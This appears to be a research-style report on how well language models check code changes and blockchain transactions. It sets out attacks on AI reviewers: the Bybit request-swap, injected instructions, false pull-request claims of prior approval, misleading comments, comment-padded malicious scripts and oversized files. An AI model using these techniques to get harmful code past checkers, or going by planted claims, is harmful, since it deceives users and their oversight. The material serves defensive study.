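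Without the website's code and the blacklists, the detection rate fell to 22%. The researchers attribute the drop to the missing website data, but they removed both sources at once, so either could be responsible. Some of the real phishing cases came from Scam Sniffer's database, and the blacklists are based on Scam Sniffer's data, so the system may have found some of those cases already listed. A new phishing site would not be on any list yet, so the 22% may better indicate how well this system could detect one with GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

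Rahman, Samiha and colleagues (2026) gave models no such help in *LLMs as Validators for Cross-Chain Bridges*. A bridge locks tokens on one blockchain and issues matching tokens on another. The researchers built a small bridge on a test version of the Solana blockchain. They made one secure version and four that each lacked one security check. One of the flawed versions let an attacker deposit a worthless token and receive valuable ones. Another let an attacker take over as administrator without the administrator's signature.

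Five models with downloadable weights, one of them tested in two settings, then read records of completed sessions and judged whether each showed an attack. The records contained instructions, logs and balances, much like the output of a simulation. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the paper's rounded detection and accuracy figures, so they may be off by a point or two.

| Model | Attacks flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Attacks correctly explained |
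|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 99% | 65% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 94% | 62% | 48% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 93% | 28% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 56% | 26% | 25% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 25% | 15% | 0% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning had a perfect detection rate because it classified everything as an attack. Llama-3.3-70B flagged all 400 records of attacks that the secure bridge had blocked, but only 100 of the 400 records of successful attacks. It seems to have reacted to error messages, which appear only when an attack fails.

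The models explained the administrator attack correctly in 83% of runs and the other three attacks in only 6%. Most of the models also raised alarms about a legitimate change of administrator, which makes the 83% less impressive. The attack and the legitimate change differed in whether the old administrator had signed, but the records left this out, so even a better model could not have recovered it. A simple rule that could check for the signature would have been right every time.

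The same models did no better with the bridge's source code. They named the planted flaw in 24% of runs, and five of the six configurations flagged the secure bridge at least 93% of the time. When the researchers restored the programmers' comments, some of which described the missing check, the models named the flaw in 60% of runs.

The study produced 16,800 responses, but the transaction half used only four attacks and four harmless sessions, each shown to every configuration 100 times. The repetitions show how consistently a model judges the same record, not how well it would judge others. None of the models was among the strongest available in November 2026, and all of them judged sessions that were already over. The results are a reason not to trust an alarm without its explanation, but they do not give an error rate for a current model inside a wallet.

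### Where could a checker have stopped the Bybit theft?

The Bybit theft shows why where a checker runs can matter more than how intelligent it is. According to Communications of the ACM, the transaction looked to the signers like a routine transfer from a cold wallet (kept offline) to a hot wallet (connected to the internet). The attackers had used social engineering to get into a Safe{Wallet} developer's computer, and had then added their own script to Safe{Wallet}'s web page (BlockSec, 2026).

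In Rivas and colleagues' reconstruction, the script changed nothing for customers other than Bybit. When a Bybit signer approved the transfer, the script saved a copy of the details, replaced them with the attackers' request and sent that to the signing device. After the device signed, the script restored the original details beside the new signature, so the remaining signers would also see a routine transfer. Once the attackers had three signatures, they submitted the transaction themselves.

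A checker could have noticed the problem only if it received the request that the device was about to sign, not the details on the web page. Even then, a shallow check would have missed it. The call data started with 0xa9059cbb, the function code of an ordinary token transfer, and the amount was zero. A decoder that read only the function code and its arguments would have described a transfer of no tokens, and a simulation that listed only balances would have shown no change.

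A simulation that listed changes to stored data would have revealed the theft, in which the address of the wallet's controlling program changed to one that belonged to the attackers. A fixed rule could block any transaction that changes this entry. A model could probably also have explained the danger, because the function that did the damage was only a few lines long. However, the attackers had not published their contract's source code, and Check Point Research's *The Bybit Incident When Research Meets Reality* notes that analysts had to decompile it.

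The signers had signed a message to Safe{Wallet}'s contract rather than a complete blockchain transaction, so such a checker would have had to work out which transaction the message authorised before it could simulate anything. *DeepTx*, which cites Bybit as a motivating example, leaves the analysis of blind signatures to future work.

Clear Signing might also have helped, had it existed. A wallet that follows the standard applies a description only to the contract addresses listed in the description's file. It would not have described a call to the attackers' unknown contract as a token transfer, and should have shown a warning instead. The signers might still have ignored the warning, because Bybit had approved an unusual request of the same type in January.

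A signer could also have caught the substitution by comparing hashes, without understanding any of the data. Under *ERC-8213*, the wallet would display a hash of the data to be signed, and the user would compare it with one that a second computer calculates from the intended transaction. The transfer on Bybit's screen and the request on its signing devices would have produced different hashes. Reading the full data on a small screen is hardly realistic, since a single approval and deposit through Safe{Wallet} fills eight pages on a Trezor, a popular signing device.

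Comparing hashes detects only a substitution. If a dishonest website had openly asked the signers for the harmful transaction, both computers would have calculated the same hash. One participant in the discussion of the proposal objected that people need a readable description to give informed consent, and that a hash does little to provide one.

Safe{Wallet}'s server could also have detected the attack, because the stolen signatures did not match the transfer details stored beside them. Rivas and colleagues found that the company has since added a check for this, though the attackers might have got around such a check by storing their real request and falsifying the page for the other signers. The researchers also suggest that companies run an internal service that compares each transaction with their own policies. Bybit, for example, could have allowed its cold wallet to send funds only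 to its hot wallet. Such a service has to act before the last signature, because after that anyone can submit the transaction.

### When a software agent makes the payment

At Bybit, people at least knew which transfer they wanted. When a software agent shops for a user, it may choose the seller, the product and the price, and the user may see none of them before the agent pays. The check then has to establish whether the user authorised the payment.

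*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes a design in which the agent first writes a "transaction intent". This is a structured statement of the desired outcome and its limits, such as the worst acceptable price, the permitted tokens and trading venues, and a deadline. The agent then prepares a transaction to achieve that outcome, and a simulation compares the transaction with the intent before the user signs.

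If a user asks an agent to buy an ink cartridge for at most $40, fixed software can check that the payment is in dollars, does not exceed $40 and goes to the shop named in the intent. It cannot check whether the cartridge fits the user's printer, or whether the payment is the first instalment of a subscription. A model can check both by reading the product page and the terms, though it may make mistakes.

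Software can test exactly whether the user's written intent allows a payment. The danger is that the intent may allow payments the user would not accept. If it allows "up to $40 to any shop", a $40 payment to a fraudulent shop passes every test. Naming a single shop allows fewer payments, but the agent will then miss a better offer elsewhere.

*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* identifies unsafe or malicious intents as the new risk in this design. If an agent misunderstands the request and checks the payment against that misunderstanding, the two will match. It is safer for the user to confirm the intent, or for a separate model to write it from the user's words alone, before the agent has read anything from a seller. Users will still be tempted to skip the confirmation, because approving every payment slows the agent down.

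The user's request may also be too vague to specify a transaction. *Intent2Tx* (2026) tests how well models turn plain requests into Ethereum transactions, using requests that a model wrote by looking at real transactions and guessing what the user might have asked for. Its instructions include the examples "Swap 100 USDT for some Pepe" and "Send all my ETH to my ledger". A transaction needs an exact address and usually a minimum amount to receive, but "some Pepe" would fit almost any price, and "my ledger" doesn't identify an address without the user's own list of addresses.

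A test of checkers would need to pair requests with wrong transactions as well as right ones. A wrong transaction might send the correct amount to a stranger or trade the correct token at a terrible price. None of the three studies above measured how often a model detects such a mismatch. If the request doesn't specify the recipient or the price, the checker can ask the user, but each question uses some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

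## Can words around the code talk a model into approving it?

Along with the code, a pull request contains a title, a description, commit messages (short descriptions of each saved change) and comments (notes in the code that the computer ignores), all written by its author. A transaction also comes with text, such as a token's name, the wording on the website that requested it and any comments in the contract's published source. Someone who wants the checker to approve something harmful can use all this text to argue for it without changing what the program does.

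Words around the code can sway a language model because it receives its instructions, the code and the description as one sequence of text. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to give the user's instructions priority over anything in the material it reads. But the model has only learned this priority from examples, and nothing enforces it. By contrast, ordinary software that decodes a transaction can't mistake a token's name for a command, because its programmers decided in advance which bytes are commands.

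### Instructions and false claims

Prompt injection is text placed in material that a model reads, meant to make the model follow the text's author instead of its user. In a code review, this text would be an instruction to give a particular verdict. A false claim is instead a reason for approval that would be valid if it were true, for example that another function already performs the check that the change deletes.

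Instructions and claims need different defences. A model has no reason to follow any instruction it finds in the code under review, so developers can train it to ignore them all. But reviewers need the claims that honest authors make, so developers can't train the model to ignore every claim. For example, if a description says a deleted check was a duplicate, a good reviewer looks for the other copy. A reviewer that ignored the explanation would reject many sensible clean-ups. Because the model has to consider claims, a false one can fool it even if it follows its user's instructions perfectly.

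### How often do injected instructions work?

Developers distinguish direct injection, in which a user tries to override higher-priority instructions, from indirect injection, in which the instructions are in a web page, file or code repository that the model reads. A model checking code for a user mostly faces indirect injection, which is also harder to resist. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October results, in which GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but 97.13% of indirect ones. This means 2.87% of indirect attacks succeeded, or about one in 35. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives a success rate of 3.77% in August for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also describes another of its models, GPT-6 Astra, as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

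Anthropic's published rate for coding tasks is lower, at 0.41% for Claude Fable 5 compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. Digital Applied (2026) takes these figures, based on 200 attempts per scenario, from the system card, the developer's published report on a model's tests. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) gives resistance rates of 87% to 100% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, depending on which model did the attacking, and only 3% to 17% for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

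These figures can't be used to rank the companies, because each comes from a different set of attacks. Results for a single model can also vary widely by setting. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

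Shared tests make it easier to compare models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The security firm Gray Swan runs a recurring contest of this kind with several large developers. Its scenarios include unintended payments, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Average success rates are higher when researchers include older and smaller models, as in the *INFUSE* (2026) benchmark, where 19.6% of attacks succeeded by one way of counting and 15.4% by another.

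The same model can also look better or worse depending on the comparison. Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark, while Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* objected that the model had become less effective at blocking injections. Both may be right, because Anthropic's own summary shows Mythos 5 doing better than one earlier model and worse than another on its coding and computer-use tests.

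Most of these tests measured whether an agent would take a harmful action, such as leaking data, not whether a reviewer would approve bad code. They suggest that the best models now ignore most injected instructions, but they provide little evidence about the effect of false claims.

### False comments in short programs

The most reassuring evidence on false claims comes from *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026). Thornton wrote 100 programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, typically 15 to 60 lines long, and put one vulnerability in each. Eight models looked for vulnerabilities in each program, once without comments and once with comments designed to keep them from reporting the vulnerability. The table shows the share of vulnerabilities they found.

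| Model | No comments | Misleading comments |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The top five models together missed 14 flaws only when the comments were present and 13 only when they were absent. Llama's answer changed on 23 of the 100 programs, but almost equally often in each direction. Thornton ran each combination once, so some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

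Thornton tried more elaborate deceptions on the first 30 programs, and they worked no better. But those programs happened to be easier than the rest. None was in Java, the language in which models missed the most flaws, so it was also harder to talk a model into overlooking a flaw in these programs.

The study could easily have missed a small effect. Thornton calculated that even if comments had made a model miss five flaws and find no additional ones, the result would have fallen just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The scoring may also have overstated how many flaws the models found. It counted a flaw as found if the answer contained a keyword for that type of flaw, so a model could get credit for repeating a misleading comment that contained the keyword. Thornton checked 14 answers to the more elaborate comments and found one such case, but 14 answers are too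 few to estimate the rate. Every program was vulnerable, so the study could not measure the false-alarm rate.

### What happens when the question contains the claim?

Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, found much larger effects when they put the claim into the question itself. They sampled 250 publicly recorded vulnerabilities from open-source projects, covering four types of flaw, and took the affected file before and after each repair. Three of the vulnerable files were empty, leaving 247 vulnerable and 250 patched files. The median file had 707 lines and the median repair changed five, so the two versions usually looked almost the same.

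Six models judged every file five times, each time with a different question. One question was neutral, two suggested that the code was vulnerable, and two suggested that it was safe, with one in each pair worded more strongly. The paper's first version, from March 2026, covered only four older, mostly small models. A later version added Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The table compares the neutral question with the one that firmly asserted the code did not have the flaw.

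| Model | Detection rate (neutral) | Detection rate ("safe") | False alarms (neutral) | False alarms ("safe") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 96.8% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 68.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 95.2% | 49.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 95.7% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 92.8% | 66.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 88.0% | 71.2% |

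GPT-4o-mini's detection rate fell from 97% to 4%, but the model could barely tell flawed files from repaired ones to begin with. Given the neutral question, it flagged about 97% of both. The reassurance mainly changed how readily the models raised an alarm. Sonnet 4.5 even became better at telling the two versions apart, because its false-alarm rate fell by 41 percentage points and its detection rate by only 22.

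The researchers examined 240 "false" alarms on patched files and found that a quarter of them pointed to another real bug. For Opus 4.5, more than half did.

They also checked whether the models' alarms on vulnerable files named the right flaw. For Opus 4.5, 54% did with the neutral question and 61.5% with the reassuring one. Multiplying these shares by the detection rates shows that Opus 4.5 identified the actual flaw in about 52% of the vulnerable files with the neutral question and about 55% with the reassuring one. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures are about 41% and 44%. With the reassurance, these two models lost almost no correct findings, and the alarms that disappeared were mostly about the wrong problem. GPT-4o-mini correctly identified only 8 of the 247 flaws after the reassurance.

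An attacker usually can't write the user's question, so this part of the study is better evidence about how to ask than about what an attacker can do. Asking "This is safe, isn't it?" makes a model more likely to say yes, especially a weaker one. But a user may unknowingly pass on an attacker's claim by copying a website's explanation of a transaction into the question.

### False descriptions of real changes

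Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026), in *SEVRA-BENCH*, tested claims that a real attacker could make. They took 150 security fixes from public projects and reversed each one to restore the original flaw. They then submitted each reversal as 15 pull requests, each with a different kind of false description, for a total of 2,250. Two inexpensive models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano, reviewed them first. The researchers discarded the pull requests that both models rejected and used the remaining 1,062 for the main test.

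Eight models served as reviewers, including the two from the first round. Each could inspect the change and search the rest of the code before deciding whether to approve. The researchers asked them for a normal review and did not mention security. They also hid the project's detailed history so that a reviewer couldn't look up the original repair.

Models were misled most by claims that the reviewer could not check, such as that colleagues had already approved the change, that an outside expert had assessed it, or that another piece of software required it. When the description included a claim of earlier approval or a compatibility requirement, the weaker models rejected fewer than 35% of the harmful changes.

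Models did much better when the description contradicted the change, for example by mentioning tests that the pull request didn't contain. A reviewer can detect that by comparing the description with the list of changed files. Another group of claims was that a deleted check was unnecessary because other code provided the same protection. The reviewers could have searched for that code, but they often repeated the explanation and approved the change without looking.

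The wording of a description alone can change GLM-5's verdict on code. GLM-5 did worst when the description claimed that the change had already been approved. It approved some changes under that claim, but rejected the same code more than 80% of the time when the description made a different one. GLM-5 could evidently find fault with the code, but often approved it when told that others had. Each review ran only once, so chance may explain some of the reversals.

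Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5 were the most robust overall. Opus 4.7 called the submission deceptive in about a quarter of its reviews. GPT-5.5 almost never did, but it investigated more than the others and rejected many changes because they didn't match their descriptions. It still approved some changes that came with a coherent story. Weaker models varied more. When a description appealed to urgency or emotion, Grok Code Fast rejected only 10% of the changes, while DeepSeek V4-Flash rejected 80%.

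A model could reject code without understanding the danger. Melo and colleagues also counted how often the models gave the security problem as their reason for rejecting it. For SQL injection, a flaw that lets outsiders alter a database command, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did so more than 80% of the time. For use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released, the figures were 30% and 20%. The models often noticed the mistake but treated it as an ordinary bug, and an author who receives such a review may well argue that the bug is minor.

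The absolute rates in this benchmark don't apply to everyday code. Each of the 1,062 pull requests had already got past Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4-nano, which makes the set difficult and puts those two models at a disadvantage. The set also contains no harmless pull requests, so it can't measure false alarms. But all the flaws were public, and a model that had seen the original reports during training might do worse on new flaws.

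Alexopoulos and colleagues tested fixed false claims on Claude Code and CodeRabbit, two review tools that real projects use. They reintroduced 33 known flaws into copies of 20 projects. When the description only named the changed files, the tools rejected 29 of the 33. The researchers then tried every combination of three kinds of standard misleading claim, 264 tests in total. Only one previously rejected flaw got through, and the tool rejected it in all five repeat reviews. When the description included a claim that the code plainly contradicted, Claude Code rejected a change it had previously approved.

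### Why do the results differ so much?

Stronger models are generally harder to fool. The reassuring question lowered Opus 4.5's detection rate by 7 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 94, and Melo and colleagues found a similar divide between strong and weak reviewers. But strength can't be the whole explanation, because misleading comments did not lower the score of Thornton's weakest model, which found only about half of the flaws.

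The length of the material probably matters too. In a 40-line program, a false comment is close to the code that contradicts it. A pull request's description can refer to other files, past discussions or other people's software, which the reviewer may have to search for or be unable to see.

Thornton's comments also included claims that no model could check, such as references to earlier security reviews, but these did little harm. This may be because Thornton asked for a list of vulnerabilities, so a model could mention the flaw and leave the user to judge the claim. The reviewers in *SEVRA-BENCH* had to approve or reject, and they weren't told to look for security problems. A reviewer that notices a flaw in that setting can still take a claim of earlier approval as a reason to approve. A user may therefore get a more reliable answer by asking "what could go wrong here?" than by asking "should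 I approve this?", although neither study compared the two questions directly.

Repeated attempts also make a large difference. In Alexopoulos and colleagues' tests, attackers who could see a reviewer's answers and try again eventually got 32 of the 33 flaws approved. All the other results above on false claims come from tests with fixed wording, so they understate the risk when an attacker can run the same checker themselves.

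### Which remedies work?

The simplest remedy is to withhold the author's words from the review tool. Alexopoulos and colleagues gave the tools the 32 approved changes again without their descriptions, and the tools caught 16. When they also withheld the commit messages and comments, the tools caught 12 of the remaining 16. The last four had also passed with the bare description, so persuasion did not get them through. Three of the four passed because of a bug in CodeRabbit, which its developers have acknowledged.

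When only the description was withheld, Claude Code caught 12 of the 17 changes it had missed, but CodeRabbit caught only 4 of the 15 it had missed. CodeRabbit was apparently influenced more by commit messages and comments, so a user can't assume that hiding one kind of text will protect every checker.

Without the description, however, the checker can't determine whether the code does what its author says. It can look for dangerous flaws, but it can't detect that a change described as a spelling correction also alters who may withdraw funds. One way around this is to have the checker list flaws from the code alone, then show it the description and let it add discrepancies to the list but not remove any flaws.

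Removing comments is more controversial. Cloudflare, a company that runs internet infrastructure, recommends it after running its own experiment. Thornton advises against it because it hurt weaker models. Without comments, DeepSeek Chat's detection rate fell from 93% to 89% and Sonar Pro's from 92% to 91%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 improved by 3 and 4 percentage points.

Thornton's evidence of harm is weak. DeepSeek Chat also scored 89% on the programs that never had comments, and Thornton's own test found no significant difference between that score and the 93%. The comparison is also uneven, since Thornton seems to have tested the remedies on a different mix of programs and comments from the one used for the baseline. One sign of this is that another remedy, which warned the model about suspicious comments, had a higher overall detection rate than the baseline even though it recovered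 none of the earlier misses.

There is better evidence that honest comments help. In Rahman and colleagues' bridge study, models named the flaw far more often when they could see the programmers' comments, though some of those comments described the missing check. Removing a hostile author's comments loses little, because that author would leave such clues out anyway. But removing an honest author's comments may take away the clue the checker needed, and the user often doesn't know whether the author is honest.

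Thornton's compromise was to run the model with and without comments and report a flaw if either run found it. This detected 96.1% of flaws at twice the cost. It is probably the better choice for code from a stranger, because a false comment could hide a flaw only if the run without comments also missed it. Combining the runs can also raise more false alarms, which Thornton did not measure. Removing comments also leaves other misleading words in place, such as the function name in the Bybit attackers' contract.

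A simpler remedy is to tell the model to treat comments as untrusted and judge only the code. In Thornton's tests, models missed 14 flaws only because of the comments, and this instruction reduced that number to 4. Requiring a fixed procedure for tracing data through the program reduced it only to 10, perhaps because the procedure drew the models' attention away from flaws it did not cover. These numbers are small, so the difference may partly be chance.

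Thornton got the best result, 96.9%, by giving the model the findings of static analysis, which examines code by fixed rules without running it. But Thornton had used the same kind of tool to confirm that all 100 flaws were detectable, so the findings could show the model where the flaw was, which they often won't do in real code. Static analysis still has an advantage, because a persuasive description can't influence its rules.

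None of this helps a checker decide whether an author's explanation is true. Melo and colleagues recommend that reviewers list the claims in a pull request, then check each one against the change, the surrounding code, the tests and the project's history. They did not test this procedure separately, but their most thorough reviewer, GPT-5.5, was also one of the hardest to fool.

Suppose the description of a code change claims that the change doesn't affect behaviour, that another function performs the deleted check, and that a maintainer has already approved the change. The checker can test the first claim by comparing the old and new code. To test the second, it should find the other function and confirm that every route to the sensitive code passes through it. The code can't show whether a maintainer approved the change, but the website that hosts the project keeps a record of approvals,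 which fixed software can look up. If there is no record of the approval, the checker should ignore the claim when judging the change.

A model can check claims about transactions the same way. It can check a token's name by looking up its address in a list of known addresses, and it can simulate the transaction to see whether it pays a promised "refund". If the model can't test a claim, such as that an offer comes from the user's bank, it can flag the claim as unverified and leave the user to call the bank.

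## Can harmful code escape a model's notice without any persuasion?

Cloudflare (2026) tested whether misleading comments could hide harmful code from language models and found that file size mattered far more. The company runs customers' small programs, called Workers, on its own servers and uses language models to help find abusive ones. In March 2026, its security team found a Worker padded with thousands of comment lines telling AI reviewers, in several languages, that the code was harmless. The team then took 100 Workers that Cloudflare had already confirmed as harmful. About half were for phishing and a third were proxies or tunnels, which relay other people's internet traffic. The team inserted between 1 and 1,000 such comments at random points in each script, in five languages, and asked seven models whether the result was malicious. It reports making 18,400 model calls in total.

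The table shows the share of scripts that the models detected, grouped by file size. A megabyte (MB) is 1,000 kilobytes (KB), or about a million characters of code.

| File size | Scripts | No added comments | 1 comment | 20 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
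| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

Without any added comments, the models caught nearly every script under 500 KB but missed more than four in five of those over 3 MB. The largest files made up a third of the collection and accounted for about four-fifths of the misses.

### Did the comments do anything?

Cloudflare concluded that safety claims in comments are best at hiding harmful code from models when they are sparse. The average detection rate was 67.3% without comments, 53.3% when comments made up less than 1% of the file, 77.0% when they made up between 1% and 10%, and about 98% or more when they made up over a quarter.

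Much of this pattern may come from file size. Twenty comments that take up a large share of a short script would be a tiny share of a 3 MB one. The group with under 1% comments therefore probably contains disproportionately many big files, which the models mostly missed with or without the comments. The group with over 25% probably consists of small files, which they mostly caught either way. Within each size group, adding 20 comments changed the detection rate by about seven points at most, and sometimes raised it.

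The results for each model are a fairer test, because they compare the same 100 scripts.

| Model | No comments | 20 comments | 1,000 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier 1 | 67% | 67% | 76% |
| Frontier 2 | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Frontier 3 | 62% | 67% | 75% |
| Cheaper 1 | 90% | 67% | 72% |
| Cheaper 2 | 65% | 75% | 91% |
| Cheaper 3 | 72% | 67% | 68% |
| Cheaper 4 | 59% | 65% | 72% |

The seven models' average score hardly changed with 20 comments, from 68.0% to 67.4%, and rose to 74.6% with 1,000. One cheap model lost 23 points, a serious failure for anyone who relies on it. At 1,000 comments, two of the frontier models sometimes returned garbled text or refused to answer. An automated system that blocks a script only when the model answers "malicious" would let the script through in those cases.

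Cloudflare does not name the models in its experiment, so nobody can repeat the test or tell how current they were. Only 13 scripts were between 500 KB and 3 MB, too few to show where detection starts to fall. The company also doesn't break down the kinds of abuse by file size. If the big files were mostly tunnels, which may break Cloudflare's rules without looking like an attack, some of the effect attributed to size would be due to content.

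The collection contained no harmless scripts either, so the false-alarm rate is unknown and the best score is hard to interpret. That score, 90%, came from a cheap model that could read only 376 KB at a time, and 46 of the scripts were larger than 500 KB. The model must have flagged at least 36 scripts after reading only part of them. It may have found good evidence in the parts it read, or it may have called almost every script malicious.

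The totals in Cloudflare's report are inconsistent. It describes running seven models on 23 versions of 100 scripts, which would take 16,100 calls, or 18,400 with eight models. But the report counts 789 valid verdicts on the unaltered scripts, more than seven models could have given. The averages by size and comment share may therefore include results that the report doesn't describe.

### Cut off or crowded out?

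A model can miss harmful code in a big file because it never received that part. Every model has a context window, which limits how much text it can take in at once. The largest in Cloudflare's test held 2.8 MB, so no model could read any of the 33 biggest scripts in full, and the team had to shorten 47 scripts to fit. A model can also receive the harmful lines and overlook them among thousands of harmless ones. Cloudflare reports both problems, but we can't tell from the 17.6% figure how much each contributed.

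*MalTotal* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V3 on 250 malicious projects in five programming languages. A quarter of the projects (25.2%) did not fit in the model's context window. The model missed 4.1% of those that fit, compared with 0.5% when it was given only a short extract containing the harmful logic. Most of the difference came from JavaScript, where it missed 7 of the 43 projects that fit and 1 of 50 extracts.

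So crowding matters, but in this test far more harmful code escaped notice because the model could not process it at all. The results on the extracts are also a best case, because people who already knew where the harmful logic was had cut them out by hand. A real checker has to find the right passage first.

Software can do some of this sorting before the model reads anything. *CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026) tested this on packages of ready-made code from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript, using 512 large files, three models and two kinds of scanner. On their own, the scanners analysed only 69.1% to 85.7% of the files. When a program first decoded disguised passages, separated out bundled libraries, kept the code that could affect sensitive operations and shortened long strings, coverage rose to at least 98.8% and the miss rate fell by up to 18.6 percentage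 points. All four researchers are affiliated with Socket, which sells package scanning, so they have an interest in the result.

Harmful code can escape notice when it is in a file that the scanner skips. On 4 June 2026, attackers compromised ai-sdk-ollama, an otherwise harmless package with more than 100,000 downloads a week. They put their code in a 4.5 MB file, and scanners often skip files that large. A checker that skips such a file should tell the user it was "not checked" instead of reporting "no problems found".

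### The same behaviour, written differently

Short code can also confuse a model if its wording or layout is unusual. In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models to work out what short Python programs would do, then rewrote the programs without changing their results. Replacing meaningful names with neutral ones lowered accuracy by an average of 4.6 percentage points, and adding code that never runs lowered it by 6.5. All the structural changes together lowered it by 14.0 points. The final version of *CodeCrash*, which also counts misleading text, reports an average relative drop in accuracy of 23.2%, or 13.8% when the models reasoned step by step.

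Three newer models trained to reason at length before answering did much better, losing less than two points to the combined structural changes. But their task was to predict the result of a short program, and the problem persists in the harder task of searching a large program for a flaw.

*Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5.2, on real C and C++ projects with known flaws. Each model had to produce an input that crashed the program. The researchers had another model rewrite the code the way developers do when they tidy it, without telling it where the flaw was. On average, the seven models succeeded on 32.8% of the original programs and 19.1% of the rewritten ones.

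The idea came from looking at successive versions of real software. Two neighbouring versions of Mongoose, a networking library, behave identically and contain the same flaw. An agent found the flaw in one version, but in the other, where two function calls are in separate files, it followed a false lead until its budget ran out.

With four times the budget, GPT-5.6 Sol recovered only part of the loss and still did 19.8 points worse on rewritten code than on the original. Averaging up to nine runs didn't close the gap either. In a sample of failures, the agent had run out of budget in only a fifth of cases. In the rest, it had produced an input that didn't work and stopped. A user who received that report couldn't tell from it that the agent had been looking in the wrong place.

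Two features of the study give reason to expect a smaller effect elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues kept only tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved on the original code, which inflates its score before the rewriting. This selection can't fully explain the drop, because every other combination of model and software also did worse on average after the rewriting. The researchers tested whether the rewritten programs behaved the same as the originals but did not prove it, so a few may have differed in ways the tests missed.

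Wrong names in code can mislead a user even when the model explains the code correctly. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) describes answers in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly explained what a piece of code did but kept using the wrong names for its parts. A user who skims such an answer may remember the wrong name instead of the explanation.

Cloudflare recommends replacing all names with neutral ones before a model reads the code, but the results of Lam and colleagues suggest that this can make the model less accurate. In programs that had meaningful names, neutral names lowered accuracy by 8.2 points, because names that describe the code correctly help a model follow the logic. However, *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code* (2026) cites work in which disguising code sometimes made models better at finding flaws. As with comments, a checker could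 read the code both with its original names and with neutral ones.

### Flaws that no single passage contains

Some flaws are hard to see because each line of code is reasonable on its own. Suppose a shop's program checks that a gift card can cover an order and then subtracts the price. If two $50 orders on the same $50 card arrive at the same moment, both can pass the check before either price is subtracted, and the customer spends the money twice. To find this flaw, a checker has to consider the different orders in which the steps of both requests could run. Two requests of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and a busy shop handles far more than two requests.

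Other flaws break a rule that holds across many files. A program may require that only an account's owner can change its settings, and enforce this in each of ten functions. If a developer adds an eleventh and forgets the check, the new function can look correct by itself. The checker has to infer the rule from the other ten functions and notice that the check is missing, but a model that receives only part of the project may never see them. *Taint-Based Code Slicing for LLMs-based Malicious NPM Package Detection* (2025) also reports that shortening a malicious package to fit a model's limit is most damaging when the harmful parts are spread over several files.

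A program's behaviour can also depend on data that the checker never sees, such as a setting on the developer's server, a price supplied by another company or the date. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues explain that JavaScript lets a running program download text and execute it as code. A model reading such a program can establish that it will run whatever the server sends, but neither the model nor a trial run today can establish what the server will send next week.

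The problem here is missing evidence rather than faulty reasoning by the model. The model can give a useful answer by naming the missing data and who controls it, so that the user can decide whether to trust that person. Many legitimate programs fetch data this way, and people would soon stop using a checker that called them all malicious.

### When the code that runs is not the code that was checked

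A correct verdict applies only to the code the checker read. Most programs depend on packages by other people, and a project often accepts a range of versions, such as "version 2.1 or later". The installer then picks the newest version that fits. If someone checks the project on Monday and installs it on Friday, they may run a package that its owner released on Wednesday.

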